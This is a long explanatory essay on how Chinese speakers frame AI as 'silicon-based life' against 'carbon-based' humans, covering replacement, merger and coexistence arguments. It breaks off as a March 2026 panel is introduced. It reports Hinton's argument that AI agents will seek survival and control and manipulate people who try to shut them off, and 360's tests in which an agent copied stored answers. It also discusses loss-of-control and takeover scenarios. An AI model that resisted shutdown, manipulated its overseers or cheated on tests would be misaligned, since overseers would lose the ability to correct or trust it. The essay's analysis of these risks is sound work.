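# "Silicon-based life" (硅基生命): how Chinese speakers set carbon against silicon when they talk about AI

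## What does "silicon-based life" mean, and how did it come to be said of AI?

"Silicon-based life" (硅基生命, *guījī shēngmìng*) is a term from speculative chemistry for organisms that would build their molecules around silicon instead of carbon. Chinese speakers talking about artificial intelligence have also come to use it for machines that run on silicon chips, and they use its counterpart, "carbon-based life" (碳基生命, *tànjī shēngmìng*), for human beings.

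Speakers use this carbon-silicon framing in very different ways. Some argue that silicon-based life will replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Others expect the two to live side by side or merge, and many use the terms only as a joke or a brand name. These uses have little to do with chemistry, but the chemistry explains where the pairing came from and why the word "life" in it should be read with care.

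### Silicon as a substitute for carbon

Every known organism on Earth uses carbon compounds for structure and metabolism, water as a solvent, and DNA or RNA for heredity. Carbon suits these roles because each atom can form four bonds, including bonds to other carbon atoms, which allows long chains, branches and rings. Chemists who consider what else life might be made of think of silicon early, because it sits directly below carbon in the periodic table and also forms four bonds. Silicon can make molecules large enough to carry biological information, and Earth's crust holds roughly 925 times as much silicon as carbon.

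Silicon's chemistry poses several problems for life. A silicon atom is larger than a carbon atom and forms weaker bonds with most elements, except oxygen and fluorine, with which it bonds very strongly. The ring structures in DNA depend on carbon's stable double bonds, whereas silicon's double bonds are mostly unstable. Silanes, the silicon counterparts of hydrocarbons, react with water, burn in oxygen at fairly low temperatures and decompose when their chains grow long. On a planet with air and water, most silicon therefore ends up in rock. In interstellar space, too, astronomers had by 1998 identified 84 molecules containing carbon but only 8 containing silicon, half of which also contained carbon.

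None of this rules out silicon life. Some silicon compounds may be more stable in sulfuric acid than their carbon equivalents, and weak bonds could help in extreme cold by letting reactions run at a useful speed. But nobody has proposed a complete set of molecules for such an organism.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, in *The Cosmic Connection* (1973), used the phrase "carbon chauvinism" for the assumption that life elsewhere must use carbon because life here does. He objected that biologists have only one planet to generalise from, but granted that carbon is more versatile than silicon and more abundant in the cosmos. Norman Horowitz, who devised experiments for the Viking landers that looked for life on Mars in 1976, put more weight on carbon's versatility and thought non-carbon life was only a remote possibility.

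Science-fiction writers used the idea more freely. Stanley Weinbaum's story *A Martian Odyssey* (1934) has a silicon creature that excretes bricks, and a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* has one that tunnels through solid rock. Both are mineral animals and have nothing to do with computers.

### Why a program on a chip does not qualify

The silicon-based life that chemists imagine would use silicon in place of carbon in the molecules that take in energy, build the body and pass on its design. To make a chip, manufacturers slice a wafer from a very pure silicon crystal and add traces of other elements, so that tiny regions of it can switch a current on and off. The crystal does not feed, grow or reproduce. The program running on the chip is even further from this kind of life, because it is a pattern of switch settings that an operator can pause, erase or copy to a different machine.

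In talk about AI, "silicon-based" is a nickname for machines, and it would stay in use even if the chip industry moved to another material. In 2013, engineers at Stanford University built a simple computer with transistors made of carbon nanotubes. If the label depended on the element, the software on that computer would be carbon-based life, like its programmers, but nobody draws that conclusion.

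A serious related question is whether a mind could run on a substrate (the physical material a mind or computation runs on) other than neurons. The answer depends on what minds are, and the instability of silanes is not evidence either way. Whether software could count as alive under a looser definition is a separate question, and some speakers, including the computer scientist Guo Yike, use their own definitions of life.

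The Chinese language made it easy for the term to move from chemistry to computing. The modifier 硅基, "silicon-based", is two characters long and attaches to almost any noun. Engineers already use it for hardware, as in 硅基芯片, "silicon-based chip". Anyone who knew that phrase and had read about silicon-based life in science fiction already knew both parts of the new meaning. This account of how the meaning shifted is a conjecture, though a modest one.

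### "The Village Teacher"

Liu Cixin's story "The Village Teacher" (乡村教师), which many Chinese readers know, set carbon-based life against silicon-based life well before the present wave of AI. Liu, who later wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, published it in the Chengdu magazine *Science Fiction World* in January 2001. An English version appeared in the Hong Kong journal *Renditions* in December 2012, according to Paper Republic's database entry on the story's translations, *乡村教师 (lit. The Village Schoolteacher)*.

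Liu's *The Village Schoolteacher* begins with a dying teacher in a poor mountain village, who is in great pain and realises he must give his last class early. Far away, near the centre of the galaxy, a war between the Carbon Federation (碳基联邦) and the Silicon Empire (硅基帝国) is nearing its end. The carbon side plans to protect itself by destroying a hundred million stars to create a barrier across one of the galaxy's spiral arms. It will spare any star with an intelligent civilisation, so it sends out ships to test for one. The ship that reaches Earth happens to pick the dead teacher's pupils. They pass because he spent his last hours making them memorise Newton's laws of motion, and humanity survives without knowing it was in danger. The examiners are most astonished that humans rely on teachers to hand down knowledge.

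The silicon side in this story is an alien civilisation. It is not AI, and humans did not build it. Humans count as carbon-based only because of their chemistry, and the carbon side is the one that nearly wipes them out. Anyone who cites the story as a forecast of war between people and machines has misremembered it.

Liu's story offered a picture of two camps, named after two elements, at war for the galaxy. People could easily have applied that picture to AI later, but how much the present usage owes to Liu is guesswork. *现实的引力与想象的边界* (2026), by 米, 刘 and colleagues, records a forum on 28 March 2026 at which the investor Mi Lei asked Liu whether AI would make humanity obsolete. Liu, who called it simply "AI" in his answer, said he saw a trend that way, with people handing over minor tasks first and important decisions later.

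### Musk's boot loader

The best-known line about humans as a stage on the way to machines comes from English. On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, wrote on Twitter: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was "increasingly probable". Arena's *The Silicon Man* explains in an essay on the remark that a boot loader is a small program that runs when a computer starts and prepares the system for the main software. It then stays on the machine with nothing left to do. The metaphor therefore implies that humans would stop mattering, though they would not have to die out.

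In Chinese, Musk's remark circulates as a slogan, in versions close to 碳基生命只是硅基生命的启动程序 ("carbon-based life is only the boot program for silicon-based life"). It is unclear who first put it that way, or when. "Carbon-based life" is a fair enough stand-in for Musk's "biological", but "silicon-based life" is a much freer rendering of "digital superintelligence". Musk named a very capable kind of software and left open whether it would be alive. Calling it "life" assumes that it would be, and turns a remark about technology into one about one form of life succeeding another.

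The slogan also leaves out the word "hope", so what Musk expressed as a fear in his 2014 post sounds like a law of nature.

Musk is partly responsible for that change of tone. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", this time without saying he hoped otherwise. In October 2026 IBTimes UK, in *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader...*, reported that he now allowed that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still worried about safety. Quoting the slogan as Musk's opinion therefore misrepresents his view in 2014 but roughly matches his view in 2025, although neither post mentions carbon or silicon.

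Musk returned to the boot loader idea in an interview with Liel Leibovitz for *God Coded*, a podcast from the American magazine *Tablet*. The episode was released on 1 December 2026, and Chinese reports the next day gave conflicting accounts of his answer. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) ("Musk's latest interview"), an edited transcript on the business site Huxiu, opens with a summary saying Musk thinks humans may be only the "boot program" of digital superintelligence but should still stand on the human team. 网易's *马斯克谈超级智能* (2026) ("Musk on superintelligence"), a report by the financial news service Wallstreetcn on the NetEase portal, says he refused to describe humans as merely a boot program.

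The exchange as Huxiu prints it explains most of the difference. The interviewer brings up the phrase, as something Musk once said, and asks whether it describes a tragedy or a law of nature. Musk replies that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and that even a human population in the trillions could not keep up. But he does not think humans should leave the stage on that account. Nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, he says, whereas humans have proved resilient, at least on Earth, and should remain as a last safeguard. 网易 gives the same reasoning and calls humans a 兜底, a backstop, for a digital superintelligence that might turn out to be harsh.

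The two reports agree on substance. Huxiu's summary presents a phrase as Musk's current verdict, but the interviewer had quoted it back to him. The other report's "refused" is a little too strong, because in Huxiu's text Musk rejects a conclusion that people draw from the old metaphor but neither repeats the metaphor nor takes it back. He also still has the fear he had in 2014. According to 网易, he said the chance that a superintelligence goes wrong and destroys humanity is not zero. In this passage both reports contrast 数字智能 ("digital intelligence") with 生物智能 ("biological intelligence"), the pair he began with, so Chinese journalists can translate Musk closely without mentioning carbon or silicon.

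### Jokes, questions and company names

Chinese writers introduce the elements when they paraphrase. Six weeks earlier, Huxiu had run a Chinese version of another Musk interview, with his biographer Walter Isaacson, under the same main headline. The list of key points at the top of that article, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) of 22 October, describes machines whose thinking and rate of improvement far exceed the physiological limits of 碳基生物, "carbon-based organisms". The list does not present the phrase as a quotation from Musk. The editors also left it unexplained, taking for granted that readers of a business site would understand it to mean people.

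Much of the everyday use is more lighthearted. People call themselves carbon-based organisms when they complain that they need sleep and the software does not, and the joke is that the term sounds too grand for the complaint. On Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site, users also turn the boot-loader slogan into a serious question, asking whether carbon-based life exists to bring about silicon-based life.

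Companies use 硅基 ("silicon-based") in their names without the word for "life". 硅基智能 (Silicon Intelligence), founded in Nanjing in 2017, makes digital avatars of people. 硅基流动 (SiliconFlow), founded in 2023, sells developers access to AI models through the cloud; its Chinese name means "silicon-based flow". In a company name, 硅基 means little more than "AI", with a slight suggestion of science fiction. It doesn't imply that software is alive or that humans will be replaced, so counting how often the characters appear would be a poor way to measure how many people believe in replacement.

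### English parallels

English has all the parts of this contrast too. In *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* (1979), a vast machine intelligence calls the starship's crew "carbon units" and does not regard them as true life forms. This is the same joke Chinese speakers make, but told decades earlier and from the machine's point of view, although the film uses only the carbon half of the pair.

The term "carbon chauvinism" also moved from chemistry to computing. Sagan used it to criticize assumptions about extraterrestrials. Later writers applied it to people who hold that AI can never be sentient or truly intelligent because it isn't made of biological material, and transhumanists use it against the view that living things matter more than a conscious machine would. In October 2017 the *Washington Post* ran a headline warning readers who thought themselves superior to AI not to be "carbon chauvinists".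 In both Chinese reports of the December interview, Musk recalls that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for insisting that human consciousness, and not only machine consciousness, should survive. That word comes from biology rather than chemistry, but Page was accusing Musk of the same prejudice.

Recent English writing also contrasts carbon with silicon. An essay in the American magazine Arena describes a future in which AI "crowds out carbon-based life on Earth", and suggests that humanity's next generation may be made of silicon instead of carbon. The essay is the last piece in an anthology called *Silicon*. In Pakistan, The News International published *What if silicon is conscious?* (2026), about a post in which Musk had called consciousness "either an illusion or ubiquitous on a gradient". Musk named no material in that quotation. The newspaper added silicon in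 its headline, much as Huxiu's editors had added carbon a month before.

English has the same idea and vocabulary, but the words seem to have become more ordinary in Chinese. An English speaker who hears "silicon-based life" with no context probably still thinks of aliens, and one who wants to joke about having a body is more likely to say "meat" than "carbon". In Chinese, 碳基 and 硅基 are short, match character for character, and work equally well in a complaint about overtime or a speech about the fate of civilisation. This is an impression of usage, not a measured frequency. If it is right, a Chinese speaker can call AI a form of life just by using the usual word, without having decided that it is one.

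## Who says silicon-based life will replace humanity, and does the argument hold?

People who predict that silicon-based life will replace carbon-based life often state only the conclusion. The argument behind it has four steps, and none of them needs either element:

1. Intelligence does not depend on its substrate, so a machine can have it as well as a brain.
2. People can copy digital minds exactly, let the copies pool what they learn, and improve them quickly.
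3. Digital minds will therefore surpass human ones.
4. They will therefore take humanity's place.

### How far Chinese speakers follow it

Several Chinese academics accept that intelligence does not depend on the material it runs on. Guo Yike, in an August 2026 interview with the newspaper 中国社会科学报 (Chinese Social Sciences Today), credited Alan Turing with the idea that thinking can exist without a carbon carrier. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma, who teach philosophy at Xiamen University, rely on the thesis that the same mental state can exist in very different materials. Yet Guo says the relation between people and machines is not about who replaces whom, and Wang and Ma argue that the two can share a harmonious society.

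Ren Zhiping, a researcher at a small Chinese publishing house, makes the point about copying in an essay that asks whether silicon-based life is superior to carbon-based life. He argues that it is, because people can duplicate and merge what AI models have learned, while a person's knowledge dies with the person. The essay is obscure and shows only that someone has made the case in these words. Liu Cixin, who is better known, also claims that AI will surpass people. 米, 刘 and colleagues record that at the March 2026 forum he relayed a comparison of AI to an express train that overtakes in an instant and keeps pulling away.

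It is much harder to find a prominent Chinese founder or investor who says outright that AI will replace humanity. Mi Lei comes close, having said at the same forum that purely carbon-based life may cease to exist, but he expects such life to combine with silicon. Chinese audiences mostly hear the outright claim from foreigners. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari told a Beijing audience in July 2017 that inorganic beings would gradually supersede organic humans. Musk's boot-loader remark came up in *Can silicon-based civilization replace carbon-based civilization?*, an episode of the technology podcast Silicon Valley 101. Geoffrey Hinton made the most detailed case.

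### Hinton's comparison

Hinton, a British-born computer scientist, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. On 26 July 2025 he gave a keynote speech titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

Hinton had used the same title for an earlier lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023). In its abstract, he explains that digital computers use a lot of energy and must be manufactured precisely, but that this lets the same model run on physically different machines. He calls such a model "immortal" because it can keep running on another machine if one breaks. The alternative is to copy biology and use very low-power analog computation, which exploits the quirks of a particular piece of hardware. What such a system learned would be useless on any other hardware,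 so its knowledge would die with its hardware, as a person's knowledge dies with them.

Hinton is therefore comparing digital with analog computation, not silicon with carbon. Engineers could build his low-power analog machine out of silicon, and it would be as mortal as a brain.

Some Chinese retellings lose this. *碳基生命 vs. 矽基智能* ("Carbon-based life vs. silicon-based intelligence"), a post by the blogger robertyjlai (2026) on the Taiwanese portal udn, credits Hinton with a judgement about how efficiently carbon-based and silicon-based intelligence evolve, and uses those two headings in a table of mortal and immortal computation. *数字智能是否会取代生物智能?* ("Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?"), a long article on the speech in 环球时报 (2025), the Chinese-language counterpart of the English *Global Times*, is more careful and keeps Hinton's terms. "Silicon-based intelligence" appears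 in it only once, when a Chinese expert complains about how the public imagines it.

According to 环球时报, Hinton supported his claim about substrate by telling the conference that people and large language models understand language in almost the same way, and that people might even be large language models. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports his argument about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He said an agent will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give it, and will seek more control to achieve them. People could not simply switch it off, he argued, because it would manipulate them as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old. Hinton compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who can either train it not to attack or get rid of it. With AI, he said, getting rid of it is not an option.

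### A sentence against a trillion connections

Hinton's case for digital superiority depends mostly on how copies of a model share what they learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units are connected. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an extract from another interview, he describes many copies of one model running on different hardware, each seeing different data. Each copy calculates a change to its weights, and then every copy applies the average of those changes. If one copy calculates an increase of 0.03 for a certain weight and another calculates a decrease of 0.01, both raise it by 0.01.

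This makes a great deal of experience available to every copy. 环球时报 repeats Hinton's example of a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and will notice trends that a doctor who has seen 1,000 cannot. A hundred thousand copies, each seeing 1,000 patients, would together see 100 million.

People have to use language instead. A twenty-word sentence has about 100 letters, and English is so predictable that each letter carries roughly one bit of information, so the sentence conveys about 100 bits. Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they share their updates. That is as much as ten billion sentences, which would take one person about 2,500 years to say, talking non-stop at an ordinary 150 words a minute.

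The gap is real, but the figure exaggerates the difference in how much knowledge is shared. Many of the trillion bits are redundant or record very small adjustments, while a listener can interpret a short sentence using everything they already know. "The bridge is out" contains far less than 100 bits of information, yet it changes a driver's plans. The method also works only between copies of the same network, so two companies cannot average the weights of two differently built models. Copies normally pool their updates during training, and a model that is answering users generally runs on fixed weights. Hinton's remark that when one model learns something the others know it too therefore describes training better than everyday use.

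Biological intelligence also has advantages. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while AI needs data centres that draw megawatts. Liu Shaoshan, who heads a robotics centre at a research institute in Shenzhen, told 环球时报 that people and animals could adapt to complicated situations from a few examples, and that digital systems still lacked a mature way to evolve by themselves. Copying and pooling make it likely that AI will surpass people at many things, but they don't establish when it will, or whether it will surpass people at everything.

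### Zhou Hongyi: a species that needs no consciousness

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has warned about AI for years, and his reasons have changed. In February 2023, *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023) reported that he expected ChatGPT to become self-aware and threaten the human race within two or three years. Five weeks later, when Musk and others called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Zhou said that AI development "should not stop" (Global Times, *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge*, 2023). The three years ended in February 2026, and AI had not taken control from humans.

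By then Zhou was emphasising agents more. At a security conference in June 2026, he called the agent "a new species" (新的物种) because it can reason, use tools and even evolve, according to *周鸿祎一小时密集输出* (2026) on the technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost). He mainly meant that nobody can predict what it will do. A company that buys a program does not expect it to work quite differently a year later without notice. 360 had spent half a year trying to make one popular type of open-ended agent safe, and gave up because it still could not predict how the agent would behave.

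His fullest statement is an interview of 14 October 2026, 钛媒体's *周鸿祎谈AI* ("Zhou Hongyi on AI"). There he calls loss of control "certain" and gives four facts that make it dangerous:

- Models have become agents that can press buttons and run production lines.
- Systems such as Anthropic's Mythos find software vulnerabilities faster than people do, including some that people miss.
- Human hackers who would score 100 out of 100 are rare, but someone can make a thousand copies of an AI hacker that scores 80, and the copies never sleep.
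- AI companies are working on systems that improve themselves, although Zhou says no mature method exists yet.

He then explains why AI would do harm without intending to. Criminals can misuse it, and it can make random mistakes, but he thinks the most likely cause is its pursuit of a goal. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, so it learns to complete them by any means, and a strong enough goal overrides the moral training added later. In 360's own tests, an agent that found the answers stored elsewhere on the disk always copied them. Zhou also recalls an American science-fiction story about an AI that is told to make ballpoint pens and wipes out humanity to get the materials. He is probably misremembering the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips.

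钛媒体 sums up the point as AI not needing consciousness to "betray" (背叛) humanity, though in the interview Zhou uses the plainer verb "harm" (伤害). He again calls AI a "species", this time because its calculations are probabilistic, but he doesn't mention carbon or silicon when he argues that it will escape control. At the March forum he did describe humans as carbon-based life facing a silicon-based species, but the contrast only made his language more vivid, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

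Zhou's claim that loss of control is "certain" is also weaker than it sounds. He compares AI to an escaped pet, which may be a mouse or a tiger, and says the only question is how much damage it does. He doubts that today's systems would cause a catastrophe. An agent that cheats on a test is already out of control in his sense, so his claim doesn't imply that AI will replace humanity.

Zhou also has something to sell. He says only another group of AIs can fight an AI that is out of control, and 360 has built such systems, including one that 钛媒体 credits with finding more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in three months. He himself accuses American AI companies of exaggerating their models' misbehaviour, partly for publicity and partly to win rules that would hold back competitors. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, made a broader accusation at a Shanghai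 conference in September 2025, saying that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI were stoking it (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025).

A commercial motive is a good reason to check Zhou's claims, but it does not make them false. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, reached two of the same conclusions in an interview with TMTPost's founder. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao (2025) reports him saying that only other advanced AIs could restrain a rogue one, and that questions about consciousness are best kept separate from questions about what agents do.

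### Chinese objections

The sociologist Yu Hai answered the replacement claim in carbon-silicon terms more than five years before ChatGPT. The Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2017) printed his reply that July to an engineer who had asked about Harari's Beijing speech. Yu said Harari's forecast made sense only if machines were conscious, yet Harari himself held that they had intelligence without consciousness. Silicon-based algorithms might manage most "carbon-based people", Yu argued, because their habits are fairly mechanical, but never the few whose minds follow no algorithm and who write the algorithms for everyone else. He put "life" in quotation marks when he wrote of silicon-based life.

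Yu found a real gap in Harari's case if replacement means that another conscious being inherits the world. But that gap is little comfort if the worry is that people will lose control, since a system can pursue a goal effectively without feeling anything. His exceptional few would not be safe either, because an AI could control the power supply without understanding them.

Other Chinese critics object to treating the two as rivals. Zhong Xinlong, of a research institute under China's industry ministry, told 环球时报 that people who set biological intelligence against digital intelligence, and deduce that one must replace the other, ignore how varied intelligence is. He thought science fiction had led people to imagine "silicon-based intelligence" as all-knowing and all-powerful. He also warned that excessive worry could make China miss its chance to develop, but that is an argument about industrial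 policy and has no bearing on whether the prediction is true.

第一财经's *AI创新者思享汇* (2026) covers a round table on carbon and silicon at the July 2026 World AI Conference, where two speakers made more practical objections. Zhao Hongyi, founder of the robotics company 宇泛智能, said it was too early to treat AI as a person, and that the stronger it became, the more firmly people should control it. Qi Peng, who works on medical robots at Tongji University, said a surgical robot could give advice instantly but a doctor must decide whether to act on it. Both were saying that people should keep control of AI, but neither gave a reason to expect that they always will. Liu Cixin had warned in March that a society which hands its complex functions to AI may become unable to take them back.

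In *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, Xie (2025), a management scholar in Hangzhou, regards AI as a small part of the wider technology of automation and rejects the idea of a new species taking over, but still thinks AI could destroy humanity. The word "replacement" tends to blur these two outcomes, but a person can reject the story about silicon-based life and still be very worried about AI.

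### From surpassing people to displacing them

The weakest part of the argument is the step from AI surpassing humans to AI replacing them. An AI that can outthink people would displace them only if it also had the means to do so and goals that led it to try. Hinton told Zhao that the problem of stopping AI from wanting control is "more or less independent" of making it smarter. He proposes building AI that cares about people as a mother cares about a baby, since a baby is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Nobody has shown how to build such an AI, but if it is possible, AI could surpass people without replacing them.

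Hinton does not treat replacement as inevitable either. Jin and Qian cite his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. That risk is alarming, but by his estimate humanity is still much more likely to survive. He also compares forecasting AI to driving in fog, because we can see a year or two ahead fairly clearly but ten years is "much too far".

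AI also still needs people to keep it running. According to an essay on Oxford University Press's OUPblog, AI would need robots to repair its hardware, recycle the materials and mine new ones before it could exist on its own, and for now it can take over only if people help it. Software alone therefore cannot suddenly replace humanity. This dependence offers less protection over a longer period, because people may help unintentionally by automating mines and factories for commercial reasons. In the worst case Hinton described in 2023, digital intelligence keeps people around for a while to run the power stations.

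AIs also don't share a single interest just because they run on silicon. Zhou's plan for defence sets some AIs against others, and both sides would run on silicon chips. A thousand copies of one model might well act together, but they would do so because they share weights and a goal, which models from rival companies don't. Humans don't form a single carbon side either, since some of them will use AI against others. Hinton expects governments to keep competing over cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover because none of them wants one.

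The danger from AI does not depend on whether it is alive. Hinton's argument that AI would try to survive assumes only that it has a goal. An agent must stay in existence to achieve anything, just as someone who wants to get to America must first get to an airport. Zhou compares self-improving AI to a virus, which people cannot eliminate because it keeps evolving. Viruses kill people, though biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive.

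Even if AI does replace humanity, that would not show that the replacement is good. Ren calls AI a better form of computation. It is better at copying and pooling knowledge, but that is no reason to prefer a world without people. Sutton and Hinton both take succession by AI seriously but draw opposite conclusions. Sutton, in a talk recorded for the 2023 World AI Conference in Shanghai, called the succession inevitable and said people should prepare for it without fear. Hinton has devoted his retirement to warning against it.

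## Who says the two will merge or live together, and does the argument hold?

Prominent Chinese speakers who use the carbon-silicon framing tend to predict something gentler than AI replacing humans. Some expect carbon-silicon coexistence (碳硅共生), in which humans and AI develop side by side and each does what the other cannot. Others expect merger (碳硅融合), in which the two become one kind of being, for example through brain implants. Speakers often shift from one prediction to the other, although a merger would end the separate human existence that coexistence is supposed to preserve.

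Guo Yike, provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, has worked out the most elaborate theory of coexistence. He launched his book 碳硅纪元 ("The Carbon-Silicon Era") at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and explained it a month later to the newspaper 中国社会科学报. He says human and machine intelligence share a physical origin and a mathematical structure, so their growing together is a deep necessity. Guo has also directed Hong Kong's generative AI research centre since 2024, according to HKUST's *Meet the Provost*.

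### Entropy and prediction error

The physical half of Guo's argument begins with entropy, a measure of disorder. A drop of ink spreads through a glass of water and doesn't gather again, because there are vastly more ways for the ink to be scattered than to sit in one place. Things left alone drift towards disorder in the same way. A living body stays highly ordered for decades by taking in food and giving off heat and waste, which add at least as much disorder to its surroundings as the body avoids. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger described this in *What Is Life?* (1944) as feeding on "negative entropy". Guo uses this description to define life as a process that continually maintains its own order against the rise of entropy. By this definition, carbon-based and silicon-based life are two evolutionary routes to the same result.

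The mathematical half is about learning. Prediction error is the gap between what a system expects and what it observes, and Guo says there are two ways to close it. Someone who expects a 20-minute drive to work and takes 30 can expect 25 the next day or find a faster road. Guo calls the first "learning". A robot does the second when it acts, changing the world until it fits the prediction. Guo draws on the theory of the "Bayesian brain", which holds that the brain keeps its expectations as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in.

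Language models learn in the first way. During training, a model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual next word only a 10 per cent chance, training adjusts the weights slightly to raise that chance. Guo compares a model to a bookworm who grows up backwards, since a baby knows something of the world before it can talk, while a model starts with language. He grants that models lack the body, emotions and social ties that shape human thought. But he doesn't accept that a different mechanism makes their thinking unreal, just as nobody says a plane can't fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

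Li Deyi (2025), another Chinese scientist, holds a view similar to Guo's. *智创未来，未来已来* describes a third cognitive revolution, whose main feature is that human and machine intelligence live and create together. The first two were the invention of writing and education and the rise of modern science. The article's keywords include "negative entropy".

### Does AI count as life?

Guo's definition of life is too broad because it also covers candle flames and hurricanes. A flame keeps its shape by drawing in wax and oxygen and giving off heat, and a hurricane draws its energy from warm seawater. Guo calls AI a "dissipative structure" (耗散结构), the physicists' term for order sustained by a flow of energy, but hurricanes are dissipative structures too, and nobody thinks they are alive.

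Whether AI meets the definition is also doubtful. A model's weights are highly ordered, but the model does not keep them that way. Technicians replace failed disks, and a company pays for electricity and cooling. The company, including its staff, is a better candidate than the model for something that maintains its own order.

The theory's link between prediction and survival also fails for language models. An animal that predicts badly where food or danger lies may die, so correcting its predictions is part of staying alive. Predicting the wrong word does no damage to a language model's chips, and better predictions do nothing to keep the chips working. Information theorists use "entropy" for uncertainty, while physicists use it for disorder in matter. The mathematics is closely related, but reducing uncertainty about a text does not resist physical decay.

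Biologists usually ask for more than order. Three of their common criteria give mixed results for AI:

- **Metabolism.** A bacterium uses the energy it takes in to build and repair itself, including the parts that process the energy. A data centre consumes electricity but does not make its own chips.
- **Reproduction.** An operator, or an agent with access to a server, can copy a model far more easily than any organism can breed. The copy still needs a machine that people built.
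- **Evolution.** Developers alter existing models, and users keep some versions and drop others. When a developer retrains an open model, the new version inherits most of the old one's weights, which is a real line of descent. People do the selecting, but farmers also selected maize, and maize is alive.

Among the criteria for life, AI comes closest to meeting evolution and is furthest from meeting metabolism. NASA's working definition of life, a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, would exclude AI because software is not a chemical system and today's AI does not sustain itself.

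*A New Form Of Life* (Haseltine, 2026) reaches a different answer because it leaves self-maintenance out of its definition of life. William Haseltine, a former Harvard Medical School professor who has founded several biotechnology companies, writes that four properties define life: reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment. He says that AI systems have all four. He answers the objection that AI depends on humans for hardware and electricity by saying that every living thing depends on its surroundings, as viruses need cells and humans need an atmosphere and a food chain.

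The comparison with viruses is a good one, but it doesn't settle whether AI is alive. A virus is inert outside a cell and needs the cell's machinery to reproduce. That is why many biologists place viruses on the border of life or beyond it, so an AI that resembles a virus belongs on the border too. Human dependence on air is of a different kind, because air does not assemble people. Haseltine's four properties may also be too easy to satisfy, since a computer virus that mutates as it spreads would have them all. He seems a little unsure about timing, too, writing both that AI systems already qualify and that people are still "in the process of creating" the new form of life.

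Other writers define life differently. In her essay *AI Is Life*, the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker writes that technology is itself life, not an artificial replacement for it. On that view, there was never a separate silicon side. *AI Will Seem to Be Alive*, in The New Atlantis, follows Aristotle in describing a living thing as oriented towards continuing, growing and reproducing its own kind of life. An agent that protects itself only to finish a task would not count as alive under that definition.

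The answer matters most for consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the British neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right, whether AI is alive bears on whether it can feel anything. But his argument would need a strict definition of life, and widening the definition can't make a machine conscious. AI currently counts as life only under definitions that don't require a living thing to maintain itself.

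### Would a shared nature make coexistence likely?

Even if Guo is right that people and AI are both alive and learn in the same way, it doesn't follow that they will get along. Similar creatures often want the same food and territory. Red and grey squirrels have far more in common than people and AI do, and the greys have displaced the reds across most of England.

Guo's better argument is about niches and does not depend on entropy. He says coexistence rests on each side finding a role the other cannot fill, with machines carrying out more of the work while people create intelligence and decide what is valuable. He accepts that this is conditional. People can keep their standing, he says, as long as they keep the ability to give things meaning, judge values and make the final choice, but whether they will keep it is disputed.

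The arrangement could fail in the way Guo himself fears most, which is that AI will have strong goals that don't match what people intend. This worries him more than AI becoming too clever. He recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetch water and never teaches it when to stop. People now use AI to improve their own thinking while AI learns from their feedback, and Guo warns that this loop could turn even a small mismatch into serious harm. The broom illustrates his second way of closing a gap, because it keeps changing the world to fit its goal. The nature that people and machines are supposed to share therefore supports his fear at least as well as it supports his hope.

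Guo's remedy is alignment. A survey of the field that he helped write proposes that AI should be robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical. He doesn't think developers can simply give a machine a list of moral rules, because human values vary and change. He wants machines to understand how those values arise. That would help, but it isn't enough, because a machine could understand what people value and use it against them, as a con artist does.

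Two Chinese philosophical papers approach coexistence without relying on physics. Wang and Ma use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that a harmonious society of humans and AI is possible. Game theory can explain why selfish parties cooperate. Suppose each party gets 3 points a round while both cooperate, 5 for betraying a partner who trusts it, and 1 in every round after trust has broken down. If the chance of another round is always at least one half, cooperating earns at least as many points on average as betrayal. But this works only because the injured party can stop cooperating. A much stronger party that can take what it wants gets 5 every round. Cooperation is therefore harder to explain once AI no longer needs humans, which is the future people worry about.

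In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia proposes going beyond value alignment to "value symbiosis" (价值共生), which rests on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. But the benefit is mutual only if AI has interests of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it. Otherwise only humans benefit, and they are using a tool rather than living in symbiosis with it.

### The panel of March 2026

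Four well-known speakers argued about merger and coexistence at the China Science Fiction Convention on 28 March 2026. The transcript by 米, 刘 and colleagues is livelier than most discussions of the subject because the speakers kept disagreeing.

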